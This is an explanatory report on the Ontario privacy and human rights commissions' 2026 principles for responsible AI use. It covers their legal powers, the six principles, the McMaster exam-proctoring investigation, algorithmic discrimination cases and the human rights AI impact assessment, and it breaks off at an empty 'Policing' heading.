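# The Ontario privacy and human rights commissions' principles on artificial intelligence

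## The two commissions and their powers over AI

On January 21, 2026, two independent bodies in the Canadian province of Ontario published *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*, six principles meant mainly for public institutions. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC) oversees the province's laws on privacy and on public access to government records. The Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) works against discrimination and promotes the rights set out in the Ontario Human Rights Code (the Code).

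The Joint Principles are guidance, and no statute makes them binding. The two bodies encourage institutions to follow them and plan to use them when assessing how organizations adopt AI. Any legal force must come from existing laws, which give the two bodies unequal powers. The IPC can order a ministry to change how it handles personal information. The OHRC can investigate, publish and litigate, but it must ask another body to order a remedy.

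### The Information and Privacy Commissioner

The Legislative Assembly appoints the Commissioner, who reports to it and is independent of the government of the day, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Role and Mandate*. The office dates from 1987. Four statutes define its work, as the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario lists them:

- the Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (FIPPA), for provincial institutions such as ministries
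- the Municipal Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act, its counterpart for local government
- the Personal Health Information Protection Act, for health care providers
- Part X of the Child, Youth and Family Services Act, for children's aid societies and other child and family services

These laws limit what institutions may do with personal information, and they give the public a right to see government records. The IPC hears appeals from people whose requests for records failed, investigates privacy complaints and comments on proposed legislation. It has already investigated AI-enabled software that watched students at one university during an online exam. The students had complained about the software, and the IPC issued guidance, Global News reported in *Ontario watchdogs release strategy for 'responsible' use of artificial intelligence*.

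Bill 194, the Government of Ontario's *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024*, widened the IPC's power to make privacy orders against provincial institutions. An older clause of FIPPA let the Commissioner order an institution to stop collecting personal information in breach of the Act and to destroy what it had collected that way. Bill 194 repealed that clause and added a section on reviews of "information practices", meaning how an institution collects, uses, keeps, shares and protects personal information. The IPC may open a review after a complaint about a privacy breach, or whenever it has other reason to believe an institution is breaking the privacy rules. It may try mediation first. It can demand records, and staff must help it read them. If it finds a contravention, and has given the head of the institution a chance to be heard, it may order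 the head to stop, change or replace the practice, or to return or destroy the personal information involved.

The IPC's powers apply to personal information, not to AI as such. An order to stop using welfare files in a scoring model might well end the model's use. It is much harder for the IPC to issue an order against a model that uses lawfully collected data but gives bad answers.

The law firm Hicks Morley describes Bill 97, a budget statute of April 2026, as giving the IPC express authority to review municipal institutions' information practices. WeirFoulds' *Bill 97 Explained* dates the key municipal privacy provisions to January 1, 2027. The same statute narrowed the IPC's jurisdiction by removing the records of the premier, cabinet ministers and their offices from FIPPA. A ministry's records about an AI project remain open to requests, but the minister's own records generally do not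 unless the ministry also holds them.

The IPC can go to court when someone ignores its orders about health information or child services, but not when someone ignores its orders about freedom of information requests, as Woodward (2026) reported in *Ontario transparency watchdog warns government is dodging its orders*. The IPC told CTV News that non-compliance had risen compared with historic trends. It had ordered the Ministry of Labour to respond by August 21, 2026 to nine requests about a skills training fund, but the ministry had sent nothing by late September. Wilfully defying an order is an offence, which the IPC calls a strong incentive to comply, but the ministry's silence suggests that this incentive is not always enough. The IPC would also be unable to go to court if a ministry ignored its order on a freedom of information request for records about a government AI system.

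The IPC has no authority over most private companies. The federal Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act governs how businesses handle personal information, and the Privacy Commissioner of Canada interprets it, as a lawyer explains in the Canadian Privacy Law Blog's *Canada's New Children's Privacy Code* (2026). The IPC does oversee doctors in private practice, because Ontario's health privacy law covers them. But it has no authority over a Toronto retailer's use of an AI tool to rank job applicants. If a university buys exam software from a vendor, the IPC has authority over the university, not the vendor.

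### The Human Rights Commission and the Tribunal

The Government of Ontario's *Human Rights Code* (1990) covers more of the private sector. It guarantees equal treatment in services, housing, contracts, employment and membership of vocational associations, on grounds that include race, sex, disability, age and creed. It binds private employers and landlords as well as the Crown, so it applies to the retailer with the ranking tool.

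The OHRC's independence is structured differently from the IPC's. The Lieutenant Governor in Council, in practice the provincial cabinet, appoints its members and designates one of them Chief Commissioner. The OHRC submits its annual report to the Speaker of the Assembly, but gives the responsible minister a copy at least 30 days earlier.

The OHRC writes policies on how to apply the Code. The Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario, a separate body that decides cases, must consider a policy that the OHRC has formally approved if a party or an intervenor asks it to. The text of the Joint Principles does not describe them as a policy of that kind, so a complainant could not count on this rule to make the Tribunal consider them. The OHRC also publishes practical tools, including a human rights impact assessment for AI, which is a structured review of whether a system may discriminate and what to do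 about it.

The OHRC can also open a public inquiry when it believes that the public interest calls for one. Its investigators may enter business premises without a warrant during working hours, request documents, question people and use the computers on site to produce records in readable form. If someone refuses, the investigators can seek a search warrant. The OHRC has already used these powers for statistical work outside AI. According to its *Litigation and inquiry strategy*, the OHRC requested data on stops, charges and use of force from the Toronto Police Service in 2017 and had an expert look for racial disparities. That inquiry produced two interim reports and a final report with more than 100 recommendations. An inquiry into a predictive model would need much the same skills and would also end in recommendations.

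The OHRC has to litigate to get a binding result. It can bring its own application to the Tribunal in the public interest or intervene in someone else's case, as it did in *Al-Turki v. Ontario* (2020). Ontario required newcomers to have their foreign driving experience authenticated by the state that had licensed them before it would credit that experience towards a full licence. The OHRC argued that this discriminated against refugees, whose chances of getting the papers depended on conditions in the country they had fled. The Tribunal agreed and ordered the Ministry of Transportation to write a new policy. The case did not involve software, but the OHRC has the same concern about algorithms, that a rule applied to everyone can burden some people much more heavily than others.

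A person who believes that an employer, a landlord or a ministry has discriminated against them applies to the Tribunal, not the OHRC. A third agency, the Human Rights Legal Support Centre, can advise and sometimes represent them. If the Tribunal finds an infringement, it can order compensation, including for injury to dignity and feelings. It can also direct a party to do whatever the Tribunal thinks will promote compliance with the Code, including in future practices. When the OHRC is the applicant, the Tribunal can only make orders to promote compliance and cannot award compensation. Breaching a Tribunal order is an offence with a fine of up to $25,000, but a prosecution needs the Attorney General's written consent.

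The deadline for applying to the Tribunal is one year from the incident, or from the last incident in a series. The Tribunal can accept a late application if the delay was in good faith and causes no substantial prejudice to anyone. The deadline for breach complaints under FIPPA instead runs from when the complainant learned of the matter or reasonably should have. The difference could be serious in cases of discrimination by software, because a job applicant screened out by a scoring tool may not learn for a long time that a tool was used, and would then depend on the Tribunal's discretion.

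### Why the Code prevails

Under section 47(2) of the Code, if another Ontario Act or regulation appears to require or authorize conduct that breaches the Code's equality rights, the Code prevails unless the other law specifically provides that it applies despite the Code. This differs from conflicts between ordinary statutes, where courts often prefer the later or more specific one. The preamble explains the Code's priority by stating that equal rights and opportunities are the public policy of the province. The Legislature can still depart from that policy, but only in explicit words that legislators can see and vote on.

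Because Ontario's Human Rights Code has primacy over other provincial laws, a ministry could not defend a discriminatory benefits algorithm by pointing to a regulation that required it to use one. Someone must still find and prove the discrimination for the Code's primacy to have any effect. Bill 194 created Ontario's AI statute, the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024 (EDSTA), which does not have this primacy. If EDSTA or a regulation under it conflicts with any other Act or regulation, the other one prevails.

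### What counts as an AI system

The Joint Principles use EDSTA's definition of an "artificial intelligence system". It covers any machine-based system that "infers from the input it receives" to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, whether its objectives are explicit or implicit. The outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. Cabinet can add other systems by regulation.

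Whether a system counts as AI under the definition depends mainly on whether it "infers". A spam filter qualifies because it infers from a message's wording and origin that the message is probably junk, while a payroll program that multiplies hours by a wage only applies a formula that somebody typed in. The IPC and OHRC say the definition matches that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. They also say it covers spam filters, computer vision, automated decision-making systems, generative AI, and large language models (the kind of model behind chatbots), along with the applications built on them. It is unclear from this list whether an automated decision system that runs entirely on hand-written rules counts.

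EDSTA defines the use of such a system equally broadly. A public body uses one if it builds it, buys it, has a contractor develop it or relies on one that is publicly available, so the definition covers a clerk who drafts letters with a free chatbot. Definitions this broad include both a spam filter and a model that flags families for a child-protection visit, without specifying how much care each requires.

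### The 2023 joint statement

The two bodies began collaborating publicly on May 25, 2023, when they issued their *Joint statement by the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario* (2023). The Ontario government had proposed a Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Framework in 2021, with draft principles and guidelines. The two bodies commended the framework as a foundation, but called for "a binding set of robust and granular rules" on AI in the public sector and described the need as urgent.

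The two commissions began their case for binding rules with the harms AI can cause. AI systems often depend on huge volumes of personal information, which institutions may fail to protect and may not have collected lawfully. Even a system trained on de-identified data can perpetuate bias against groups that the Code protects. People have trouble challenging a decision when they cannot see its basis. Generative systems produce flawed content, and it is unclear how a government can answer for it. The commissions added that these risks grow when nobody evaluates a system properly before and after adoption, and that the harm can be worse when the people affected have had no say.

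They also pointed to a legal gap. The European Union was then debating its Artificial Intelligence Act, and Canada's federal government was debating the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but neither proposal would have covered Ontario's public sector. The province would have to write its own rules if it wanted any for its ministries and hospitals.

The two bodies named five guardrails: safety, privacy, accountability, transparency (including access to information) and human rights. Five of the six Joint Principles of 2026 have almost the same headings. The sixth, validity and reliability, is new as a heading but grew out of the concern about flawed output and poor evaluation.

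The statement's argument is thin. It cites no study or Ontario case to support its claim that badly governed AI has proved unsafe. It also proposes no regulator, penalty or deadline, and the later dispute over Bill 194 centred on who would enforce the rules.

### From the statement to the principles

Patricia Kosseim, as Commissioner, and Patricia DeGuire, as Chief Commissioner of the OHRC, led the two bodies at both joint steps, although the 2023 statement names neither. DeGuire signed as Chief Commissioner in January 2026. Kosseim was still in office that spring, when, according to Law360 Canada's *Ontario FOI changes 'one of the most serious attacks'*, her office said it was "disappointed" by the exclusion of ministers' records.

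- **May 25, 2023:** The IPC and OHRC issue their joint statement.
- **May 13, 2024:** The government introduces Bill 194, promising in a release that Ernie Hardeman MPP reposted as *Ontario Strengthening Cyber Security and Protecting People Online* (2024) to lay the groundwork for responsible use of AI.
- **November 25, 2024:** Bill 194 receives royal assent, which the Government of Ontario's *Ontario Gazette Volume 157 Issue 49* (2024) records.
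- **December 2024:** The government releases its Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive (the OPS AI Directive), which binds ministries and provincial agencies.
- **January 29, 2025:** EDSTA comes into force under the Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025), though its duties on AI still depend on regulations.
- **January 21, 2026:** The two bodies publish the Joint Principles, with statements from Kosseim and DeGuire in the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Privacy and Human Rights Commissions release joint principles for responsible use* (2026). Descriptions that date the principles to 2025 are mistaken. In a letter to the Secretary of Cabinet, the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *IPC-OHRC Principles and the OPS AI Directive*, both commissioners set the principles beside the government's directive and ask for the two to work together.

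## What the six joint principles require

### Legal force

The Joint Principles add no legal duties of their own. The law firm Torys wrote in *Ontario's IPC and OHRC issue principles for responsible AI use* (2026) that they do not necessarily impose further obligations, and the law firm DLA Piper called them non-binding in *IPC and OHRC lay down new principles for responsible use of AI*. Commissioner Patricia Kosseim described them as an open disclosure of what the regulators expect in the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Interview on Principles for the Responsible Use of AI in Ontario* (2026).

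A university breaks no law just by ignoring a principle. But some important words in Ontario's privacy law are open to interpretation. FIPPA lets an institution collect personal information when that is "necessary" to a lawful activity, and a regulation under it calls for "reasonable" security measures. The IPC has to decide what those words mean for an AI system, and institutions now know that it will have the principles in mind when it does.

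The word "must" in the principles can mislead because it sometimes describes an expectation rather than a legal requirement. The two bodies write that AI systems "must meet independent testing standards", but FIPPA does not require independent testing. They also write that institutions need clear lawful authority to use personal information, which FIPPA already requires and the IPC can enforce.

Kosseim said in the interview that the principles concern Ontario's public sector, but Global News presented them as guidance for private companies too. Her description fits the IPC's powers. Private employers would still be wise to read the human rights principle, because the Code already applies to them.

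### Life cycle and roles

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission divide the life of an AI system into five stages and ask institutions to check each stage against the principles relevant to it.

1. Design, data and modelling: developers set the system's objectives and assumptions, collect and check the data, and build or choose a model.
2. Verification and validation: they measure the model against its objectives, for example by counting false positives and false negatives.
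3. Deployment: the institution puts the system into use.
4. Operation and monitoring: staff track performance, and may send the system back to an earlier stage for redesign or retraining.
5. Decommissioning: the institution retires a system that has reached the end of its life, or that keeps producing unexpected outputs nobody can correct.

When an institution retires a system, it keeps the system, its data and its past outputs for as long as the law requires, so that it can explain old decisions and find out whom the system's errors affected.

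The checks an institution must make depend on whether it is a developer, a provider or a user. A provider develops or trains AI systems, or puts them on the market. A user is an individual staff member or agent who relies on a system at work but did not design or supply it, although most of the duties fall on institutions. The two bodies do not define a developer, and their definition of a provider already includes developing. If a school board buys a tutoring chatbot, its teachers are users, but the board fits neither definition. The sensible reading is that the board is responsible for what its teachers do with the chatbot.

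### Valid and reliable

A valid system does the job the institution uses it for, and a reliable one keeps doing it. Transcription software that drops the word "not" from every sentence is consistent but not valid, because its notes are wrong. Software that transcribes well in January but badly after an update in March is not reliable.

To show that an AI system is valid, an institution needs objective evidence that the system meets the requirements of a specified use, judged against independent testing standards. To show that the system is reliable, it needs evidence that the system performs consistently over a set period in the places where the institution plans to use it. The system must also work under other conditions, especially where outcomes may differ among Ontario's communities.

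Good evidence would be a test report from someone other than the vendor, with error rates for the actual task, followed by the same measurements at intervals after launch. The institution would also have to check its own records, since the two commissions warn that even a very good tool gives poor results if the data is inaccurate or incomplete.

The two bodies do not name the testing standards, set an acceptable error rate or define "regularly", so two hospitals could test the same tool to very different depths and both say they had complied.

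### Safe

The safety principle covers harm to human life, physical and mental health, economic security and the environment, as well as breaches of rights. An institution must monitor a system throughout its life, protect it against cyberattacks and confirm that it can withstand unexpected events. If staff want to use the system for something new, they need a new assessment, because a chatbot that is safe for answering questions about library hours may be dangerous on a crisis line.

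An institution must switch off an unsafe system, temporarily or for good, and review the harm to the people affected. To show that it is ready, it could provide security test results, a dated assessment for each use and a shutdown procedure that staff have tried.

Safe systems must "make evident when they are producing unexpected outputs". This is technically harder than it looks, because a language model often words wrong answers as confidently as right ones. An institution will usually need people or separate software to catch the errors.

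### Privacy protective

Under the privacy principle, developers should follow "privacy by design", building in privacy protections from the start. An institution should use no more personal information than its purpose requires, and reduce its need for such information by removing identifying details or using synthetic data. It should tell people whether, when and why an AI system uses their information. Where appropriate, people should be able to see and correct information about them, including information the system generated. A privacy impact assessment, a statement of legal authority and a clear notice would be the natural evidence of compliance.

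The two bodies call the six principles equally important, which doesn't help an institution decide what to do when they conflict. For example, an institution may need to know who belongs to which community to check whether a tool works equally well for each, but the privacy principle encourages it to hold less of that information.

The protection people should have from automated decisions depends on the risk. If a process is not high-risk, they should have at least a right of review, so that they can contest the result afterwards. For a high-risk process that can materially affect their well-being, they should be able to opt out and have a human decide. The two bodies do not say whether a human must carry out the review, and they do not define high risk beyond the reference to well-being. An institution could therefore avoid offering the opt-out by classifying its own system as lower-risk.

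In an endnote, the two bodies admit that AI strains some basic ideas of privacy law. Privacy laws limit collection, but AI systems usually work best with large and varied data. The laws also restrict the use of information to the purpose for which an institution collected it, but developers sometimes reuse it to train models. Limits on retention lose some of their effect because a model may keep what it learned after the developer deletes the training data. AI systems can sometimes re-identify people in data that an organization has tried to anonymize, which weakens de-identification, one of the privacy protections that the two bodies recommend under this principle.

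### Transparent

The transparency principle has four requirements. Suppose a ministry has a tool that picks out benefit applications for extra checks.

- The tool is visible if the ministry publishes a plain-language account of its purpose, data sources and possible effects, from design to retirement. The ministry must also tell people when they are interacting with AI or reading something it generated.
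- It is understandable if the ministry knows how it works and why it makes mistakes, and keeps enough technical information to account for past decisions. Vendors should design and document their products so that this is possible.
- It is explainable if staff can describe how and why it produced a particular output. An applicant would get a simple explanation, and a regulator a more detailed one.
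- It is traceable if the ministry has records of the type of algorithm and its settings, the training and validation data, and past failures and evaluations.

A ministry could easily meet the first with a good web page about the tool, but still fail the third because nobody there can tell an applicant why the tool chose their file. It is especially hard to establish why a large language model produced a particular output. The two bodies do not say whether an institution should give up a useful system that it cannot fully explain.

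### Accountable

To be accountable, an institution should name someone to oversee each system, with the authority to pause or retire it. It should assess the risks beforehand, through privacy, human rights and algorithmic impact assessments, and keep a record of its design decisions. It should inform the groups those decisions affect, let them challenge the results, and have a way to handle complaints and freedom of information requests. The two commissions also call for whistleblower protection and review by an independent body with enforcement powers, which no institution can set up alone.

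The evidence here is mostly paperwork, such as a record naming the responsible official, a decision log and a file of complaints with the replies. These documents do not establish what "human-in-the-loop" means. The two bodies want human oversight throughout the life cycle, with real-time intervention "as needed", which could mean that a person approves every output or that a person can stop the system if something goes wrong. Approving every output would be impractical for a spam filter, while being able to stop the system may be too little oversight for a decision about someone's income.

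The sixth principle, "human rights affirming," requires institutions to prevent and remedy discrimination in their AI systems and to respect the freedoms in Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

### McMaster University's exam software

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC) had applied much of this thinking two years earlier, in *Privacy Complaint PI21-00001* (2024). A student complained in January 2021 about software that McMaster University used for online exams. The student did not want the IPC to pass on their name, so the IPC opened its own investigation.

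McMaster used two programs from the company Respondus. LockDown Browser stops students from searching the web or opening files during an exam. Respondus Monitor records students through their webcams, and its AI analyzes their facial expressions, posture, gaze and speech for signs of cheating. The instructor gets a report of what the AI flagged and can ask the university's Academic Integrity Office for the recording. McMaster said it had reviewed recordings in two investigations since 2020, and that both students faced misconduct charges.

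Kosseim found that McMaster could lawfully collect this information. No statute expressly authorized the collection, so it had to be "necessary" to the lawful activity of running exams. Under the Ontario Court of Appeal's strict test, information that is merely helpful does not qualify, and an institution that can achieve its purpose another way must do so. Kosseim accepted that everything Respondus Monitor collected was "technically necessary" for proctoring with that tool, even once in-person exams were possible again.

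This reasoning takes the choice of tool as given. Once a university has picked software that tracks students' eyes, data on where they are looking becomes necessary. The 2026 privacy principle, which limits personal information to what the "intended purpose" requires, has the same weakness if an institution can define its purpose as running a particular product. Kosseim herself was uneasy about this. When McMaster claimed discretion to use online proctoring "irrespective of necessity", she replied that the necessity test still applied.

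She did find that McMaster had broken the law in other ways. Its notice to students was inadequate because the explanations were scattered over several web pages. Respondus also used samples of the recordings to improve its product and could share them with researchers under contract. McMaster described this data as anonymized, but Kosseim held that a recording of a student is personal information even without a name attached. Students had not consented and could not opt out. The contract did not prevent this, although Respondus had said publicly that it did not use data from the European Union or California for research or product improvement.

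Kosseim made seven recommendations and asked McMaster to report back within six months. The university should write one clear notice, and get a written undertaking that Respondus would stop using recordings to improve its product without consent. If Respondus did not promptly agree and comply, McMaster should stop using Respondus Monitor until it had a better contract. Respondus should also delete the data at least once a year. The seventh recommendation was a set of extra guardrails for AI, most of which reappear in some form in the Joint Principles:

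- an algorithmic impact assessment (accountable)
- the choice of an in-person exam for any student (privacy protective)
- an informal way to challenge a flag before formal misconduct proceedings (accountable)
- scrutiny of where the software's training data came from (transparent, under traceability)
- continued monitoring for biased results (valid and reliable, and human rights affirming)

Kosseim also recommended that institutions consult students, particularly those from vulnerable or historically marginalized groups, ideally before adopting AI. The Joint Principles are weaker on this point because they call for institutions to inform affected groups and let them challenge decisions, but not to consult them beforehand.

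The principles go further on testing than the investigation did. Kosseim warned that Respondus Monitor may "see" cheating where there is none, but she gave no figure for how often it had wrongly flagged students at McMaster. An institution following the validity principle would need such a figure before deploying the software.

The principles might not give students the opt-out she recommended. They offer one for high-risk "automated decision processes", but at McMaster the software only raised flags, and an instructor decided what to do about them. A university could argue that there was no automated decision to opt out of.

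Kosseim also cited research suggesting that proctoring software flags people with darker skin more often, but said findings under human rights law were outside her mandate. Her privacy conclusions were also recommendations. Bill 194 later added a review power to FIPPA under which the IPC could order a university to stop a vendor from reusing recordings.

### Comparison with the government's directive

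The Ontario Human Rights Commission has published the two commissions' own side-by-side comparison of the OPS AI Directive's principles with theirs. The main differences are these:

| Question | OPS AI Directive's principles | Joint Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Why use AI? | To benefit the people of Ontario, for a well-defined purpose | No separate principle |
| Does it work? | It works as intended throughout its life cycle | Objective evidence and independent testing standards |
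| What does safety cover? | Mainly privacy and data security | Also life, health, economic security and the environment |
| When should it stop? | No rule on decommissioning | When it becomes unsafe, with a review of the harm |
| What must the public learn? | How the institution uses AI, with meaningful explanations | Also how the system works, its data sources and its possible effects |

The commissions explain that they left out a beneficial-purpose principle because the public interest underlies all six principles. Another of the Directive's principles, that AI use be justified and proportionate, also includes a requirement that the six lack. Public servants are to start from the problem rather than the technology, and to use AI only in proportion to the problem. A system could be accurate, safe, private and well documented and still waste money. Under a problem-first approach, McMaster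 would have considered whether it still needed AI proctoring once students could return to the exam hall.

The commissions may overstate how much their principles differ from the Directive's on safety. The Directive's safety principle focuses on data, but its beneficial-purpose principle also requires institutions to mitigate "direct and indirect risks" to Ontarians, which could include harm to health or income. The comparison also covers only the Directive's principles, so the Directive's other requirements may narrow some of these gaps.

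The commissions say that their principles add practical detail, and they clearly do on transparency and impact assessments. They are less specific about thresholds, and a ministry that reads both documents still does not know which test to run or which systems count as high-risk. The principles are more detailed than the other document but, unlike it, have no legal force. Kosseim told Global News that she hoped regulations would come "sooner rather than later" and give all public institutions binding rules.

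### AI in health care

On January 28, 2026, a week after the Joint Principles came out, the IPC issued guidance on AI scribes. DWW's *New guidance released on use of AI scribes by health information custodians* describes a scribe as a transcription tool that uses speech recognition and language processing to summarize patient visits. Some scribes also draft referral letters and messages to patients. The guidance sets out the Joint Principles and duties under Ontario's health privacy law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario released guidance on AI scribes*. Torkin Manes's *Responsible use of AI scribes in the health care sector* reports that the IPC published a checklist with the guidance for organizations considering developing, buying or using a scribe.

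This guidance is also non-binding, as Aird & Berlis note in *The rise of AI scribes*. Clinics still have reason to follow it, because the IPC can enforce its health privacy orders in court.

Canada's federal, provincial and territorial (FPT) privacy regulators later included the same six principles in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health and Health Research* (2026), which they adopted on September 15, 2026, and announced on October 29. They ask everyone involved in health AI to meet all six at every stage of a system's life. They cite Ontario's principles alongside guidance from Alberta, British Columbia and Yukon, so they clearly knew the Ontario text, but the citation does not prove that they took the six principles from it.

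The resolution is more specific than the Joint Principles about what developers should do. They should know where their training data came from and confirm that its source was lawful. They should also make systems auditable, test them routinely in real conditions and avoid designs that manipulate people into giving up their privacy. Governments should align their laws with the six principles and legally require developers, buyers and users of health AI to have governance frameworks. In the Yukon Information and Privacy Commissioner's *Canada’s federal, provincial, and territorial privacy commissioners and ombuds call for the...* (2026), Kosseim said that AI could give physicians more time for care, but warned of unauthorized uses of health information and of biases that harm marginalized groups most.

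## Algorithmic discrimination and how the OHRC would prevent it

### Discrimination without intent

An organization can break the Code without meaning to. Adverse impact discrimination happens when a rule or tool that applies equally to everyone burdens a protected group more than others. The Law Commission of Ontario and Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment* (2024) gives the example of a schedule that requires all employees to work on Friday evenings, which is a problem for anyone with religious observances at that time. The schedule treats everyone the same, but it fails the test of substantive equality, which depends on a measure's actual effects on people in different circumstances.

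In a hypothetical example, a city receives 200 applications for a clerical job, 100 from women and 100 from men. Its screening software rejects anyone who has been out of work for more than six months in the past five years. The software has no information about applicants' sex, but it rejects 30 of the women, most of whom were out of work to care for children, and only 10 of the men.

The manager who bought the software only wanted to save time, but good intentions are not a defence. There is also no fixed percentage at which a disparity becomes discrimination. Under the assessment, the pattern must be significant and not just the result of chance. With 200 applicants, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times. If there were only ten women and ten men, and three women and one man were rejected, the difference could easily be due to chance.

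The city could still try to justify the rule. In a 2024 submission on a hiring bill, the Ontario Human Rights Commission set out the test from *Meiorin*, a Supreme Court of Canada decision. An employer must show that its standard is rationally connected to the job, that it adopted the standard in good faith, and that it cannot accommodate the person without undue hardship. The city would probably fail on the last point, because a clerk could read the 40 rejected applications in a day.

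### The human rights affirming principle

Under this principle, institutions must prevent and remedy discrimination, and make sure everyone can share in the benefits of AI. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission want institutions to look for systemic discrimination while they design and deploy a system, and to adjust the training data if monitoring reveals bias. This applies to anonymous data too, since a model can disadvantage a whole neighbourhood without identifying anyone who lives there.

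The two bodies also warn against "the uniform use of AI systems with diverse groups", which may cause adverse impact discrimination. This advice is puzzling at first because treating groups differently can also be discriminatory. The Code does allow "special programs" that relieve disadvantage, but a city that set a lower threshold for women would need to show that it was doing so as part of such a program. The two bodies don't explain what non-uniform use would look like. The most sensible reading is that an institution should test a tool separately for each group and offer an alternative to people the tool serves badly. For instance, a clinic that triages patients through an app may also need a phone line for people whose disability prevents them from using it.

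The principle also covers Charter freedoms, which bind governments but not private companies. Institutions must not use AI to "unduly target" people who take part in public or social movements. Nor may they put marginalized communities under "excessive" surveillance, which can deter people from associating freely. It would be hard to defend police use of facial recognition on footage of a peaceful rally just to list who was there. A more accurate system would do more harm, because it would correctly identify more of the protesters. The words "unduly" and "excessive" leave most of the less obvious cases open to interpretation.

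### The evidence

The Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) presented its evidence of algorithmic discrimination in *Bill 194, Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector*, a 2024 letter to the minister responsible for the bill. Most of the cases it cited come from other countries.

The clearest Ontario case is the Peel District School Board, west of Toronto, which used an AI system to screen people applying to teach. Three independent reviewers examined the board, and the Government of Ontario's *Reports from the review of the Peel District School Board* dates their report to February 28, 2020. According to the OHRC's letter, they found that the system chose candidates who resembled earlier successful hires and "may have" screened out qualified racialized candidates. The OHRC's submission on the hiring bill states as fact that the system did so. "May have" is the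 safer wording, because neither the letter nor the submission gives the number of candidates rejected or a breakdown by race.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly investigated 20,000 families for child-benefit fraud, according to the Ontario Human Rights Commission, which cites *The Guardian*. An algorithm had singled people out for their ethnicity or dual nationality. About 10,000 of the families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some went bankrupt. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

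Denmark used AI to look for welfare fraud. The letter, citing *Wired*, reports about 50,000 investigations, of which 8% led to some form of punishment. The authorities suspended benefits during investigations. The 8% figure is good evidence of false alarms but weak evidence of discrimination, which would require comparing rates across groups. Denmark's human rights and privacy authorities provided stronger evidence when they found that the system used race, family status, age, gender and disability to raise people's risk scores.

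The letter's fourth main case, from a 2019 study in *Science*, concerns software that American health networks used to score patients' medical risk. Hospitals had devoted fewer resources to Black patients than to equally sick White patients, so the software wrongly rated the Black patients as healthier. As a result, Black patients had to be much sicker than White patients to get the same care.

The Dutch and Danish systems used protected characteristics directly, so removing those fields would have been an obvious first step. In the Peel and American health cases, deleting race from the data would not have fixed the problem, because the past decisions recorded in the data were unequal.

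The foreign cases are much better evidence of how algorithmic discrimination could arise in Ontario than of how common it would be. OHRC research found that Indigenous and racialized children are overrepresented in the province's child welfare system, so a model trained on those files could learn the same pattern. But the letter identifies no Ontario children's aid society or hospital where this has happened, and the Danish punishment rate can't be used to predict the results of an Ontario fraud model. Ontario should not count on the Code to prevent such failures, since Denmark and the Netherlands also had laws against discrimination.

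### The human rights impact assessment

The OHRC's main practical tool is the questionnaire it published in November 2024 with the Law Commission of Ontario, the province's law reform agency. Any public or private organization can use it. The two commissions recommend a team with technical, legal, human rights, business and community advocacy expertise. The team should complete the questionnaire when it first explores the idea for a system, again before outsiders get access to the system, within 90 days of any material change, and once a year.

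Part A has 26 questions, in five steps:

1. **Purpose (questions 1–4).** The team describes what the system does, ranks its objectives, identifies who could benefit or suffer, and explains why it prefers AI to the alternatives.
2. **Risk (5–13).** A system may be high risk if it influences decisions and also operates in a field such as employment or health care, uses biometrics, tracks behaviour or can influence people on a large scale. It is also high risk if its field has a history of discrimination concerns or if it could affect a historically disadvantaged group.
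3. **Differential treatment (14–19).** Before launch, the team checks the results for each protected ground, looks for proxies (data that stand in for a protected characteristic, such as a postal code for race) and records anything it cannot test.
4. **Justification (20–22).** The team considers whether the system is meant to help a disadvantaged group, whether it harms the people affected, and whether there is a justifiable reason for the difference.
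5. **Accommodation (23–26).** The team checks that people with different needs can use the system, and that it takes children's interests into account.

A team that finds no high risk in the second step can stop there. Few teams in the public sector will be able to, because almost any service could affect a disadvantaged group. The answers then place the system in one of six categories:

| Category | Situation | Main advice |
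|---|---|---|
| I | Not high risk | Reassess yearly and after material changes |
| II | Sensitive context, but no influence on decisions | Watch for changes in how people use it |
| III | High risk, no differential treatment found | Keep testing and take steps to reduce risk |
| IV | High risk, and the team cannot test for differential treatment | Act as if there were differential treatment, and improve the testing |
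| V | Differential treatment that fits a legal exception | Keep auditing, with expert advice |
| VI | Differential treatment without a justification | Consider limiting or abandoning the system |

Part B has 33 questions about reducing the risks, covering internal procedures, disclosure and data, consultation, and testing. One question is which measure of fairness the team chose and why. The choice can affect whether the software counts as fair. In the invented example, the software fails "demographic parity" because 70% of the women pass and 90% of the men do. "Equal opportunity" compares pass rates only among qualified applicants, and the software might satisfy it.

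The city's software should be in category VI. It influences hiring, it relies on gaps in work history (which the assessment itself lists as a proxy for women), and the city has no good justification. But the instructions, read literally, put it in category V. A system qualifies if the team answers "yes" to any one of questions 20, 21 and 22, and question 21 is whether the system harms people. The guidance under question 22 also says that differential treatment is "likely not discrimination" if there is no justifiable reason for it, which is backwards. These are clearly drafting errors, but a team without a lawyer could reach the wrong conclusion about a harmful system.

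The assessment is voluntary, and completing it does not protect an organization from liability. Writing for the Law Commission, not the OHRC, Lindsay and Thomas (2025) called a completely voluntary assessment insufficient in *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment Backgrounder*. They want a legal duty to assess human rights, outside review of high-risk systems, and a public registry where government bodies would have to post at least a summary. Many private companies had suggested a certificate that they could rely on if someone challenged their system. The Law Commission refused because no assessment made in advance can rule out later violations. The refusal is right in principle, but it leaves companies with less reason to document problems with their own systems.

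There is little public evidence that anyone uses the assessment. The University of Waterloo's *AI Human Rights Impact Assessment for Educators* (2025) adapts it for teaching, and AMCTO, an association of Ontario municipal administrators, recommends it to municipalities in its *Human Rights AI Assessment Tool*. Neither shows that an institution has changed or abandoned a system because of the assessment's results.

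### Policing

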